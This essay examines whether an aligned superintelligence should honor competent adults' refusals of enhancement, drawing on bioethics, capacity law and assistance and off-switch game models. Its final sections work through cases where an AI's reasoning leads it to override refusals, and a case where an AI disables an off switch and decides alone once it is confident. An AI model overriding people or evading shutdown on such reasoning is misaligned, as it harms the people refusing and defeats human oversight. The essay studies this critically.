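# Whether an Aligned Superintelligence Should Honor Human Refusals of Enhancement

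## The question and three example refusals

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise people's bodily or mental capacities, or their lifespan, beyond what is usual for healthy humans. Bioethicists have debated it seriously since the 1990s, mostly asking whether adults who want a sharper memory or several more decades of life should be free to have them. Transhumanists favor wide access and individual choice. Their opponents, whom they call bioconservatives, fear that altering human nature would deprive people of their dignity. Both camps usually picture one person who wants the enhancement and another who would forbid it.

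A superintelligence could reverse that picture. It is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every domain, including predicting and persuading people. Suppose it is aligned, meaning that its goals serve humans as its makers intended and it cares how people's lives go. It can make an adult healthier, smarter or longer-lived and judges that this would be good for her, but she says no. Should her refusal settle the matter, and if so, why?

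Medicine has an answer to a smaller version of the question. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Bob, who needs a feeding tube to survive after a stroke. Bob understands that the operation carries minimal risk and substantial benefit, but he decides that it is not worth the risk to him and declines. Groll assumes everyone agrees that the doctor ought to leave Bob alone, even if she thinks the operation would be good for him. She may still try to change his mind.

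Ordinary facts about doctors could explain much of that agreement. Doctors misjudge what patients can live with, operations cost money, and a profession allowed to operate on unwilling people would probably abuse that power. The question here assumes that none of these problems arises. The AI has no bad motive, such as profit, control or the convenience of its makers. It rarely makes mistakes about the medicine or about what would make this person's life go better. Enhancement costs almost nothing, causes almost no pain and takes almost no care away from other people. Neither accepting nor refusing it harms anyone else.

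Each assumption removes a reason people normally give for restraint. Opponents of imposed improvement often point to twentieth-century eugenics, when governments tried to improve their populations through coercion and social prejudice. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005), a transhumanist essay, draws on that history to argue against imposing a single solution on everybody from above. But much of what was wrong with eugenics was malice and error, and the AI is assumed to have little of either.

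The assumption about drawbacks is stronger than it looks, because real enhancements involve trade-offs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) explains that a longer life may bring prolonged frailty, and that faster reflexes that help a fighter pilot may cause errors in an airline cockpit. The AI must have counted such losses and still judged the enhancement worthwhile.

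The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued that there is a duty to develop and spread moral enhancement because humanity may not survive without it. John Stuart Mill's principle, the starting point of Dworkin's *Paternalism*, could allow such interference, because it permits power over an adult to protect other people. It does not permit power over him for his own benefit, which is the only reason the AI can offer.

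The case for interference is strongest when the usual objections are removed. Arneson (1998) states it in *Paternalism* as the claim that if one can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. The assumptions are artificial, and a person facing such an AI could hardly verify that they hold. But they are useful because if a reason for honoring a refusal still holds under them, it does not depend on the AI being clumsy or corrupt.

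The examples below also assume that nobody has asked the AI to push or agreed to be pushed. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at several universities and AI companies, separates consented guidance, where users authorize a system to hold them to their own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, where someone else sets or enforces those goals. A man who tells an AI to nag him about exercise, for example, has consented to the nagging.

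### Enhancement, treatment and the case of aging

In bioethics, "enhancement" usually means a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what restores or sustains health. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, defines it slightly more broadly as raising capacities that are not diseased, injured or impaired, even if the result stays within the normal human range. Under either definition, the same technology can be used for treatment or enhancement. Ankle surgery, for example, is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage.

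A rival definition drops the contrast with treatment and counts as enhancement any biological or psychological change that raises a person's chances of a good life. One objection, raised in a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), is that this would include nutrition, sports training and academic study. A worse problem for this report is that anyone who refuses an enhancement would, by definition, be refusing a better chance of a good life. Whether the refuser would be better off is one of the things in dispute, and a definition in terms of capacities and lifespan leaves that open.

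The line between treatment and enhancement is least clear for aging. Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, imagine an intervention that gives an 80-year-old the stamina, eyesight and reaction time of his twenties, and they find "therapy" and "enhancement" equally natural names for it. Common tests for the distinction also disagree. If health means functioning as well as people of one's own age and sex, a spry 84-year-old woman has nothing to treat, so rejuvenating her is enhancement. If treatment means fighting disease, the answer depends on whether aging is a disease. Blackford reports that the disease view is gaining ground in biomedical science, but that most participants in the enhancement debate consider slowing aging a paradigm of enhancement. He does too, with reservations.

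The stakes are large under either name. Bostrom and Roache estimate that curing all heart disease and all cancer would add perhaps eight or nine years to life expectancy in the United States, because people whose bodies have aged soon die of something else. They estimate that without aging, life expectancy would be around 1,000 years. A person could therefore accept every ordinary treatment, refuse only rejuvenation, and still give up nearly all the years she might have lived.

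Whether rejuvenation is called treatment or enhancement matters less to the refusal than one might expect. Policymakers and doctors drew that line to limit what patients can demand and what insurers must pay for, not to decide what patients may refuse. Bob's feeding tube is treatment by any definition, and his refusal still stands. If a competent person may refuse treatment he needs to survive, it is hard to see how calling rejuvenation a treatment would by itself entitle anyone to impose it.

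The label could still do harm if an AI acted on it. In *How likely is AGI to force us all to be happy forever*, a question on the forum LessWrong, the poster worries that an advanced AI would regard declining endless life as a form of suicide and would forbid a finite lifespan. One commenter points out that human rules against suicide are neither universal nor absolute, and that some people would make an exception for a clearly fixed and stable wish.

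### What counts as a refusal, and what counts as an override

A refusal is a person's expressed decision not to undergo an enhancement. Someone the AI has never asked has not refused, nor has someone who has heard the offer and is undecided. Someone who says "Ask me again in five years" has decided that the AI should wait, but not whether to accept the enhancement after that. If she is 84, she may die before then without the enhancement, although nobody chose that outcome. Refusals are also limited in scope, so a man who refuses a change to his memory has not refused a new heart valve.

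The AI may not enhance someone just because they have not refused. Groll illustrates this with what he calls the No Will problem. If Bob does not know that he needs a feeding tube, he has no view about it, so a doctor who hides the need from him and operates does not act against his will. She is still being paternalistic, though. In another of Groll's examples, Sabina secretly pays off the debts of her friend Ernest, who has never considered that anyone might do so. An AI that enhanced people before they had thought about it would be acting as Sabina does, but with far more at stake.

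An AI overrides a person's standing refusal when it enhances her despite it, which it can do in three ways. It can use force, by sedating her and carrying out the procedure. It can deceive her, by hiding the active substance in her blood-pressure tablets. Or it can manipulate her, by influencing her moods and company and timing its questions until she says yes. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on how AI systems can wrong the people they assist, names coercion and deception as frequent means of unjustified paternalism. Manipulation belongs with them and is easier to miss, because her consent is on record by the time the procedure starts.

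A superintelligence can correct a person's mistake or argue openly with them without overriding their refusal. Bostrom recommends education, encouragement and persuasion to anyone who thinks others are choosing badly. He had human persuaders in mind, and his advice is harder to accept when the persuader can predict which sentence will change someone's mind.

### Ruth, Daniel and Mei

Ruth is 84 and lucid. The AI offers to return her body to the condition it was in at 25, and she declines because she thinks that a life should end and that hers is near its proper length. She is not in pain or despair. *Against immortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in its case for abolishing death that people who want to die mostly want to because of something they would rather fix, such as extremely poor health. Ruth differs from them because rejuvenation would fix her health without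 changing her reason for declining.

Daniel is a widower who refuses a memory enhancement because he mistakenly believes it would erase his memories of his late wife. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes judgments that are mistaken by the person's own standards from those mistaken only by someone else's. Daniel's is the first kind, because he wants to remember his wife and the enhancement would help him do so. His case is a natural candidate for soft paternalism, the view that interfering for a person's own good can be justified only when the choice was not substantially voluntary. It also fits the idea of extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) describes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as roughly what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were.

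The AI offers Mei a large increase in intelligence. She understands what it would do and refuses because she values the person she is. She has made no mistake, yet the AI predicts that she would be glad if it enhanced her anyway. Blackford, discussing the philosopher Nicholas Agar, explains how both can be true. Radical enhancement changes the values a person later uses to judge the choice, so she may welcome a decision that was wrong by the values she had when it was made. Blackford himself thinks most people's values include some openness to having those values change, which is how anyone comes to have children or join an army, but Mei's openness does not extend to this enhancement.

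*Beneficent Intelligence* treats interference as unjustified when a person acts on well-informed and considered values. This describes Ruth and Mei but not Daniel, at least until someone has told him the truth.

### Four roles that a refusal can play

People who agree that the AI should respect a refusal may have quite different things in mind.

One reason a refusal matters is that it is evidence. Patients know things about their own lives that doctors do not, so a no is a sign that the treatment would suit them badly. The strength of this evidence depends on what the listener already knows. If the AI foresaw Ruth's refusal and her reasons for it, it learns nothing new from hearing her say no. If it had confidently expected a yes, it has misunderstood her somewhere and should be less confident in the rest of its estimate.

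A refusal can also matter because living by one's own choices is part of what makes a life go well. On this view, an imposed benefit is worth less than the same benefit freely chosen. Put crudely, suppose rejuvenation would do Ruth 100 units of good. The AI serves her better by leaving her alone if forcing it on her would do 120 units of harm, but not if it would do 30.

Or the refusal is a constraint on what others may do to her, however much she would benefit. Groll imagines a doctor who takes Bob's wish very seriously, weighs it with everything else, and operates. Groll thinks the doctor acts wrongly, because a competent person's will is not just another consideration to weigh. Van Oosterum calls this the exclusionary strategy and finds it in Groll and two other philosophers, David Enoch and Jonathan Parry. Roughly, the refusal excludes the person's own good from the reasons on which others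 may act. If the benefit were ten times greater, the constraint would still hold, whereas a refusal that serves as evidence or as an ingredient might give way.

Finally, honoring refusals may be a rule worth keeping for its general effects. Arneson distinguishes this practical argument, that a policy of permitting paternalism does more harm in the long run than a strict ban, from the argument that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whatever its consequences. The practical argument relies on human error. Under our assumptions the AI would rarely err, but even a small error rate matters when an agent deals with everybody. An AI that misjudged one refusal in a hundred among fifty million refusers would harm half a million people, and many more would have reason to fear it. Still, the argument supports only a presumption, a point made about Mill's utilitarian reasoning in the textbook headnote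 to Dworkin's essay. Where the AI could be sure that an exception would help and would have no wider effects, the argument gives it little reason to follow the rule.

The outcome for Ruth depends on which of the four roles her refusal plays. If it is only evidence, the AI rejuvenates her, having already taken her reasons into account. If it is an ingredient of her good, the AI must weigh perhaps centuries of healthy life against the harm of living past what she sees as her life's proper end. If it is a constraint, the AI lets her die of old age. If it is protected by a rule, the AI also lets her die, unless someone can write a safe exception.

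The views hardly differ at first in Daniel's case, because all of them favor telling him the truth. They diverge if he hears the correction and does not believe it. His refusal is then nearly worthless as evidence about the enhancement, but whether it still constrains the AI depends on whether a false belief can void a refusal. Making an exception for mistaken refusers creates another problem, because the AI decides who is mistaken and might conclude that Ruth is mistaken about death.

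Mei refuses enhancement, but she is predicted to be glad later if her refusal is overridden. That prediction seems to favor overriding her, and it may reduce the loss an override would cause her, if a few days of violated will are weighed against decades of approval. But if her refusal is a constraint, her gladness comes too late to serve as permission. As a general rule, treating predicted approval as consent would also permit almost any change to a person that altered her standards enough to make her approve.

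## Which refusals count as competent and voluntary

Even people who would leave Ruth and Mei alone usually accept that some refusals, such as a delirious patient's, should not stand. Soft paternalism allows interference only with choices that are not voluntary enough. In its standard example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, a man is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the official could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge were only risky, Mill thought the official should warn him and then let him decide.

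The philosopher Joel Feinberg built a theory on this example in *Harm to Self* (1986). He held that others may stop a person from harming only himself when his choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or when they need a moment to find out whether it is. Ignorance, coercion, drugs, violent emotion and missing mental abilities all make a choice less voluntary. No choice is perfectly voluntary, so Feinberg asked whether it was voluntary enough, and he set a higher standard for choices that were riskier or harder to undo. Den Hartogh writes in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (2015) that Feinberg considered soft paternalism hardly paternalism at all, because the official who grabs the man is doing what the man really wants. If the man hears about the bridge and still wants to cross, Feinberg would have the official let go, since holding on would be hard paternalism.

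Daniel resembles the man at the bridge because his refusal rests on a false belief about the memory enhancement. But Mill allowed force because there was no time to warn the man, and Daniel's enhancement can wait until next month. The AI can correct him in ways he is likely to trust, for example by introducing him to widowers who have had the enhancement or by answering his doctor's questions.

Suppose Daniel still does not believe the AI. Den Hartogh points out that Mill's man has nothing invested in his belief that the bridge is safe, so his annoyance at being stopped fades once someone explains the danger. A woman with dementia whose family stops her from spending her own money does not react like that. Her family may be able to justify the interference to others, but not to her. Daniel is somewhere in between, because his mistake is tangled up with his grief. His doubt may also be reasonable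 even though the AI is right, because he cannot check what a much more capable mind tells him about his own brain.

Even if Daniel's mistake invalidates his refusal, he has not consented. The official who pulls the man back from the bridge leaves him free to cross later, whereas enhancement would permanently change Daniel's brain. Stopping Daniel from doing something irrevocable, such as signing away any future chance of the enhancement, would be closer to what the official does. Soft paternalism therefore gives the AI a good reason to keep the offer open and a much weaker reason to enhance him. If Daniel were dying and a similar mistake led him to refuse the only cure, delay would be fatal. His case would then be much more like that of the man at the bridge, and Feinberg's view could permit the treatment.

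### Four abilities

Daniel is misinformed, but nobody would say he can't make decisions. Doctors assess that ability with a model developed mainly by the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes its four parts as choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning.

Choice is the ability to communicate a decision, which some stroke patients lose while their minds are still active. Ruth, Daniel and Mei all have it.

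Understanding means grasping the basic facts. Ruth needs to know that rejuvenation would restore her body and that without it she will probably die within years. She does not need to know how the treatment repairs cells, just as Bob can refuse a feeding tube without knowing how surgeons insert it.

Appreciation means believing that those facts apply to oneself. The encyclopedia gives the example of a confused elderly woman whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She can repeat what they told her, but she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed, so she may fail this test. A Christian Scientist who rejects the same advice because she believes only prayer heals does not fail it merely by disbelieving her doctor. If Daniel hears the correction and rejects it, he is closer to the Christian Scientist, since he has misjudged whom to trust but has not lost touch with reality.

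Some theorists hold that appreciation also requires being able to imagine what each possible future would feel like. Mei cannot imagine being vastly more intelligent, but neither can anyone else, including people who accept the enhancement. Psychologists have found that most people are poor at predicting their feelings even about ordinary events, so this test would disqualify nearly everyone.

Reasoning means using the information to reach a decision, usually by weighing risks and benefits in light of one's own aims. Theorists leave the standard vague because a precise one might exclude most people. Ruth meets any plausible version of it, since her refusal follows directly from her view of how long a life should be.

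Critics of the model doubt that these abilities are enough. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten young women with anorexia and found that they scored about as well as healthy people on the standard test of the four abilities. Yet most of them intended to keep losing weight, and they ranked thinness above family, work and even life. Many readers feel that these patients cannot really decide about treatment, but the four abilities do not explain why. Tan and her colleagues suggested that the illness had produced these values. An AI might be tempted to argue similarly that mortality has shaped Ruth's mind and taught her to value her own ending.

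Den Hartogh thinks the problem in such cases often seems to be that the patient holds the value ambivalently or only for a short time, and that it clashes with what she has cared about for most of her life. He thinks the cause of the value is the wrong thing to look at. He also thinks reasons have to be intelligible as aiming at some human good. He imagines a healthy, contented man who wants to die at 42 simply because Elvis Presley did, and says we could not be satisfied with that explanation. Ruth's view passes both tests, because she has held it steadily and many people would understand it. Den Hartogh is wary of letting others check a person's values, since they can easily slide from asking what she really values to asking what she ought to value.

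### An unwise decision and the case of C

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 made a version of this model law in England and Wales. Under the Act, a court presumes that an adult has capacity. Anyone who claims otherwise must prove that, because of an impairment of the mind or brain, the adult cannot understand, retain, or use and weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a decision. Nobody may treat an adult as incapable merely because her decision is unwise.

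In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (2015), Mr Justice MacDonald applied these rules to a woman of about fifty whom the court called C. A suicide attempt had damaged her kidneys, and she was refusing the dialysis that kept her alive. One doctor put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95 percent. C cited pain, exhaustion and the fear of lifelong dialysis, and she did not want to grow old, be poor or live without what she called her "sparkle". Two psychiatrists concluded that she lacked capacity because she would not accept her good prognosis or picture a future in which she recovered. A third thought she had capacity, though the judge found serious faults in his report.

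The hospital conceded that C could understand, retain and communicate information, so the case depended on whether she could use and weigh her prognosis. The judge, MacDonald, found that she could. She had told one of the psychiatrists that she knew she could get better but did not want to. He distinguished being unable to weigh a fact from considering it and giving it no weight, which a capable person is free to do. He also found that her doctors had been less consistently hopeful than the psychiatrists supposed. A doctor had told her, the day before one of her refusals, that nobody could predict how far she would recover. MacDonald dismissed the hospital's application and added that her doctors could go on trying to persuade her.

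He called the case finely balanced, and his summary of the law, which the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy describes as "then-authoritative", is no longer the latest. But if C had capacity, Ruth plainly does. She has no psychiatric diagnosis, she has not tried to kill herself, and her reason for refusing does not depend on a disputed prognosis. C's case also shows how an AI's offer could remove some people's reasons for refusing. Much of what C dreaded about the future was aging and losing her looks. Rejuvenation would have dealt with both, but it would do nothing about Ruth's reason.

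MacDonald repeated another judge's warning that everyone who looks after a vulnerable adult, judges included, may feel drawn toward whatever finding protects her. An AI that cares about human welfare would feel the same pull, or something that works like it, because a finding of incapacity would allow it to help. Better predictions would not fully correct for this, because how well Ruth understands her options is a factual question, but whether she understands them well enough that others must honor her decision is a moral judgment, as den Hartogh stresses.

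### Whether graver choices require more capacity

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed a sliding scale for judging competence in a 1986 article and later in their book *Deciding for Others*. On their view, the more a patient stands to lose by a choice, the more ability she needs before others have to respect it. They argue that doctors assess capacity because they want to protect people whose abilities are failing as well as respect patients' freedom, and that protection matters more when the choice is more dangerous. Refusing a safe, lifesaving treatment therefore requires more ability than choosing between two similar antibiotics. English judges have reasoned similarly. In *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson held that a more serious decision requires a greater capacity.

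Buchanan and Brock accepted the odd consequence that a woman can be competent to accept a treatment and, on the same afternoon, incompetent to refuse it. The bioethicist Mark Wicclair objected that abilities do not work like that. The Stanford entry illustrates the point with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelet nine times out of ten and does not become a worse cook when her place at chef school depends on the next one. Wicclair also feared that people who favor paternalism would set the standard of reasoning unattainably high whenever they thought the risk was great. An assessor who regards a refusal as a disaster could raise the standard, find that the patient falls short and override her, while claiming to respect every competent refusal.

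Den Hartogh thinks that Wicclair's objection defeats only the version of the scale that sets different bars for accepting and refusing. Authority to decide does not depend on what one decides. If people accept a government's authority over the rules of the road, they drive on whichever side it chooses. Likewise, a patient who lacks the authority to say no also lacks the authority to say yes. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, similarly treat competence as the ability to make a certain kind of decision, whatever the person decides. Den Hartogh argues that the bar can still rise with the risks, as long as it rises equally for accepting and refusing.

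Both versions of the scale fail when centuries of life are at stake. On Bostrom and Roache's estimate, Ruth is giving up roughly nine hundred years, far more than any patient has lost by refusing treatment. If the required level of competence keeps rising with the years at stake, no human being will meet it. Under the original version, everyone who accepted rejuvenation would then count as competent and everyone who refused it as incompetent, so there would be little point in asking. Under the repaired version, nobody could competently accept it either, and even a man who had wanted rejuvenation all his life would need a guardian's consent. Most theorists of capacity also insist that most ordinary adults must count as capable most of the time. A defender of the scale could answer that "most of the time" allows an exception for one extraordinary choice, but although the consequences of Ruth's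 choice are extraordinary, its main terms are easy to understand.

How much the required standard of capacity should rise with the stakes also depends on why it rises. The usual explanation is that doctors are balancing a patient's autonomy against her interests. In *Mental capacity, legal competence and consent to treatment* (2004), the psychiatrist Alec Buchanan offers another explanation, that people want more room for error when the consequences are serious. If the errors are mistakes about the patient's abilities, this explanation helps Ruth, because a superintelligence would know almost exactly how well she understands and reasons and so would need very little margin. Wicclair held a similar view, that assessors should demand stronger evidence of capacity, rather than more capacity, when more is at stake. But if the standard rises to balance autonomy against interests, knowing Ruth's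 abilities more precisely does not lower it.

Den Hartogh's own conclusion is more radical. He would stop treating competence as a yes-or-no question and would openly weigh a person's abilities together with the risk of harm, how central the decision is to her sense of herself, and how invasive the interference would be. This would also end the sharp distinction between soft and hard paternalism. His approach does not obviously favor overriding Ruth. An enormous number of years is at stake, but few decisions are more central to a person's sense of herself than how to end her life, and remaking her whole body against her will would be extremely invasive.

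He also challenges anyone who prefers a fixed bar to explain why it should be set at one level and not another. If only self-government mattered, he argues, almost anyone able to choose at all should pass. He concedes that the strongest argument for a fixed bar is that people judge other people's real interests badly. That argument loses most of its force here, because the AI is assumed to judge those interests well. Anyone who still wants a fixed bar needs a reason that does not depend on the assessor being fallible, such as the idea that a competent adult is sovereign over her own life.

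### Wikler's argument

The bioethicist Daniel Wikler posed the underlying problem in a 1979 article about adults with mild intellectual disabilities. Other people restricted these adults' freedom to make contracts or decide about medical care, on the grounds that they were less able to look after themselves. Wikler asked why, if people of average intelligence may restrict the less able because of this difference in ability, gifted people may not restrict people of average intelligence for the same reason.

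The usual reply to this is that competence is a threshold. Anyone who can manage the tasks of ordinary life is competent, and being more intelligent doesn't make them more so. Wikler thought this reply was incomplete, because people decide how difficult those tasks are. Contracts and bank accounts are about as difficult as the average person can manage. If society made them simpler, more people would count as competent.

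Wikler extended the argument to enhancement in a 2009 chapter, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in *Future Incompetence* (2009). Wikler observes that some people with intellectual disabilities do not seem dull to themselves on certain farms but become so when they move to the city. He argues that the majority arranges society to suit itself, which makes its less able members incompetent, and then takes away some of their rights to protect them from the surroundings it has built. Humane societies leave them as much freedom as they safely can, but nobody supposes that they have an inalienable right to a society simple enough for them to run their own lives in. Wikler then imagines that some people, but not all, greatly enhance their intelligence, and asks whether they would be within their rights to take rights away from everyone else, presumably with humane intentions. He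 answers, "In a word: yes." Hanson asks paternalists who think their superior minds entitle them to run other people's lives whether they would accept the same treatment from people with greatly enhanced minds.

Medicine does not judge a patient's competence by comparison with the most capable mind around. Bob's surgeon understands the operation far better than Bob does, and that gap alone does not cancel his refusal. If competence were relative in this way, every human would be incompetent beside a superintelligence. That would void Ruth's refusal, but also all her other decisions, including what to have for lunch, and the consent of people who want to be rejuvenated. Enhancement would not solve the problem, since an enhanced human would still be incompetent beside the AI, and the AI would be incompetent beside a better one.

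If competence is a threshold, Ruth, Mei and nearly every other adult meet it. Mill seems to have had a threshold in mind when he limited his principle of liberty to people "in the maturity of their faculties", a phrase quoted in *A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation*. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) similarly argues that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict incompetent ones for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to do the same to ordinary adults.

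The answer to Wikler's point about the shelf depends on who raises the shelf. A superintelligence could make contracts, medicine and public life as simple as people needed. If it made them bewildering instead, it would create the incompetence that it then cited as grounds for taking over. Enhanced neighbors could also raise the shelf. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* discusses the possibility that greatly enhanced beings could introduce political arrangements too sophisticated for ordinary humans to take part in, much as adults now exclude children. In such a society Mei might need a guardian for her taxes. That would give her a reason to reconsider her refusal, but it would not make the refusal incompetent, because she can understand that she will need a guardian and still prefer that to enhancement.

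Another reply accepts the threshold but says that no unenhanced mind can meet it for some choices. Just as a four-year-old cannot decide about surgery, perhaps no ordinary adult can decide about a vast increase in intelligence. This does not seem true of Ruth. MacDonald notes that a patient has to use and weigh only the salient factors, and under the Act a person does not count as unable to understand if she could follow an explanation suited to her, in simple language or with pictures. A superintelligence would be better at explaining than anyone before it, and almost any adult can follow "you would be healthy for centuries".

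Some of what Mei would gain might consist of thoughts that nobody can explain in terms she has. The AI could then argue that it should enhance her first and let her decide afterwards. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) point out in *Autonomy and Enhancement* that cognitive enhancement can increase autonomy by improving people's ability to reason, so the AI could even present this as respect for her autonomy. But then no one could competently refuse the enhancement without having already undergone it. English law would not find that Mei lacked capacity, because having an ordinary human mind is not an impairment. That may look like a technicality, since a person who cannot understand a choice could need protection whatever the cause.

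The requirement that Mei understand the enhanced life before refusing it is more doubtful. She knows the life she would keep, and she knows that she cannot assess the other one. Many sensible people turn down irreversible changes for that reason. If her ignorance is a problem, it is a bigger one for people who accept enhancement, since they are agreeing to something they do not understand. An AI that disregards her refusal on this ground would have to disregard their consent too.

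## Refusal as evidence about what is good for the person

If Ruth and Mei are competent, the AI cannot dismiss their refusals as confusion, but it can still treat those refusals as evidence about what would be good for the two women. Computer scientists have modeled this idea mathematically, hoping to build machines that defer to people because deferring is the best way to help them.

### Assistance games

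The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks it is dangerous to give a powerful machine a fixed objective, because people describe their objectives badly. He proposes a different design. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates its three principles: the machine's only aim is to realize human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and it learns about them ultimately from human behavior.

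Russell and his colleagues turned the idea into a game, now called an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows her preferences, while the robot has only probabilities for what they might be and revises these as it watches her. The robot learns her desires without adopting them, so if she reaches for coffee every morning, it learns to make her coffee but does not start wanting coffee itself.

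Both players gain when the robot understands the human's preferences, so she has a reason to teach it, even by acting against her immediate preference. In one of the paper's games, the human makes two items, paperclips or staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 51 cents to her and a staple 49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But the robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth $45.90, when 50 of each would be worth $50. She does better to make one of each, which costs her two cents and shows the robot that she likes both.

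People can also refuse an offer because of what accepting it would signal. Ruth might turn down a hip repair she would mildly like because she fears the AI would take a yes as a sign that she wants rejuvenation. An AI that concluded from her refusal that she didn't want the repair itself would misunderstand her.

### The off-switch game

The same group used this framework to ask when a robot would let a human stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off. In Mei's case, the action is the enhancement, and refusing it corresponds to pressing the switch.

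Let U be how much better or worse off the enhancement would leave Mei by her own preferences, with 0 for leaving her as she is. The AI does not know U, but it has a probability for each possible value, and E[U] is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. An AI that decides alone enhances her if E[U] is positive and otherwise does nothing. Deciding alone is therefore worth

max(E[U], 0).

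Now suppose the AI asks her and does what she says, and that she is a perfect judge who accepts exactly when the enhancement would be good for her. She then gets U when it is positive and 0 when it is not, so deferring is worth

E[max(U, 0)].

Deferring to the person is worth at least as much on average as enhancing them regardless, which is worth E[U], or not enhancing them, which is worth 0, because max(U, 0) is never below U or 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is strictly better whenever the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is very confident that the enhancement is good.

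Suppose the AI thinks the enhancement is worth +10 to Mei with probability 0.9 and -40 with probability 0.1. Enhancing her without asking has an expected value of 9 - 4 = 5. Deferring to her has an expected value of 9, because she accepts in the good case and refuses in the bad one.

### When people refuse good offers

People sometimes misjudge what is good for them, and the argument for deferring to them depends on how often they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch. They also prove that an AI that is certain what is good for someone has no reason to defer to her unless she never errs.

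Suppose the AI makes Mei's offer to 1,000 people about whom it knows equally little. The enhancement would benefit 900 of them by 10 points each and harm the other 100 by 40 points each. All 100 people who would be harmed refuse, but so do 540 (60 percent) of those who would benefit. If the AI defers to the refusals, only 360 people are enhanced, and the average gain across the whole group is 3.6 points. Enhancing everybody would produce an average gain of 5 points.

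The AI can also look at the 640 refusers alone. Enhancing them all would do 5,400 points of good and 4,000 of harm, a net gain of about 2.2 points each. A refusal lowers the AI's estimate from 5 to 2.2, but that is still positive, so the AI overrides the refusal. It did not need to ask, since it would have enhanced people whatever they said.

If only 20 percent of the people who would benefit refuse, 280 people refuse in total, and enhancing them would do 1,800 points of good and 4,000 of harm. A refusal is then strong evidence that enhancement would harm the person, so the AI defers. Deferring and overriding are equally good when people refuse about 44 percent of the offers that would benefit them.

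| Share of good offers refused | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring | Value of enhancement, given a refusal | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 9 | -40 | Defers |
| 20% | 5 | 7.2 | about -7.9 | Defers |
| about 44% | 5 | 5 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 60% | 5 | 3.6 | about +2.2 | Overrides |

The threshold can be far lower than 44 percent. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth imagines an AI assistant called Rob that is 90 percent sure Alice would like an expensive hotel. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. The gain from asking is so small that Rob does better to book without asking if her answers mislead him more than about 1.2 percent of the time. They might mislead him because he mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

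Neth uses the case to separate learning from deferring. Under standard assumptions, an ideal reasoner never expects to lose by gathering free information before it decides. But deferring to Alice means doing what she says even when everything Rob knows, including her answer, favors doing something else. The mathematics gives Rob a reason to listen to her, but it supports obeying her only while her judgment is good enough compared with his.

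### Why deference fades

In the example, the AI thought there was a 10 percent chance that enhancement would be bad for a given person. Suppose it studies each person more closely and lowers its estimate to 1 percent for most of them. For these people, the threshold drops from 44 percent to about 4 percent. Those who refuse one good offer in five were safe from being overridden before but no longer are, although they are no worse at judging offers. At a 0.1 percent chance of harm, the threshold is about 0.4 percent.

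Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for an AI whose uncertainty follows a bell curve. Its incentive to defer is the variance of its beliefs about U, multiplied by how strongly the person's choice responds to the real value of U, minus what the AI would expect to lose if her refusal were a random event unrelated to U. As the AI learns more, the variance shrinks, and the product shrinks with it. An AI that knows almost exactly what would be good for Ruth would therefore treat her refusal much as it would treat a random event.

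The AI need not learn from refusals at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that in their model the human's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself. A superintelligence would have many other sources, such as Ruth's diaries, her conversations and its knowledge of millions of people like her.

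An AI that knows enough gains nothing by deferring even to a perfectly rational refuser. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) studies versions of the game in which each player sees only part of the situation. It proves that if the AI observes everything the human observes, it can do as well as possible without ever waiting for her decision. The same is true if she can tell the AI everything she has observed, so a frank conversation about why she is refusing could remove the AI's reason to let her decide. Conversely, if Ruth knew everything the AI knew and never reasoned badly, the AI would lose nothing by leaving the choice to her. But a human mind cannot absorb everything a superintelligence knows, so in practice the AI has the advantage.

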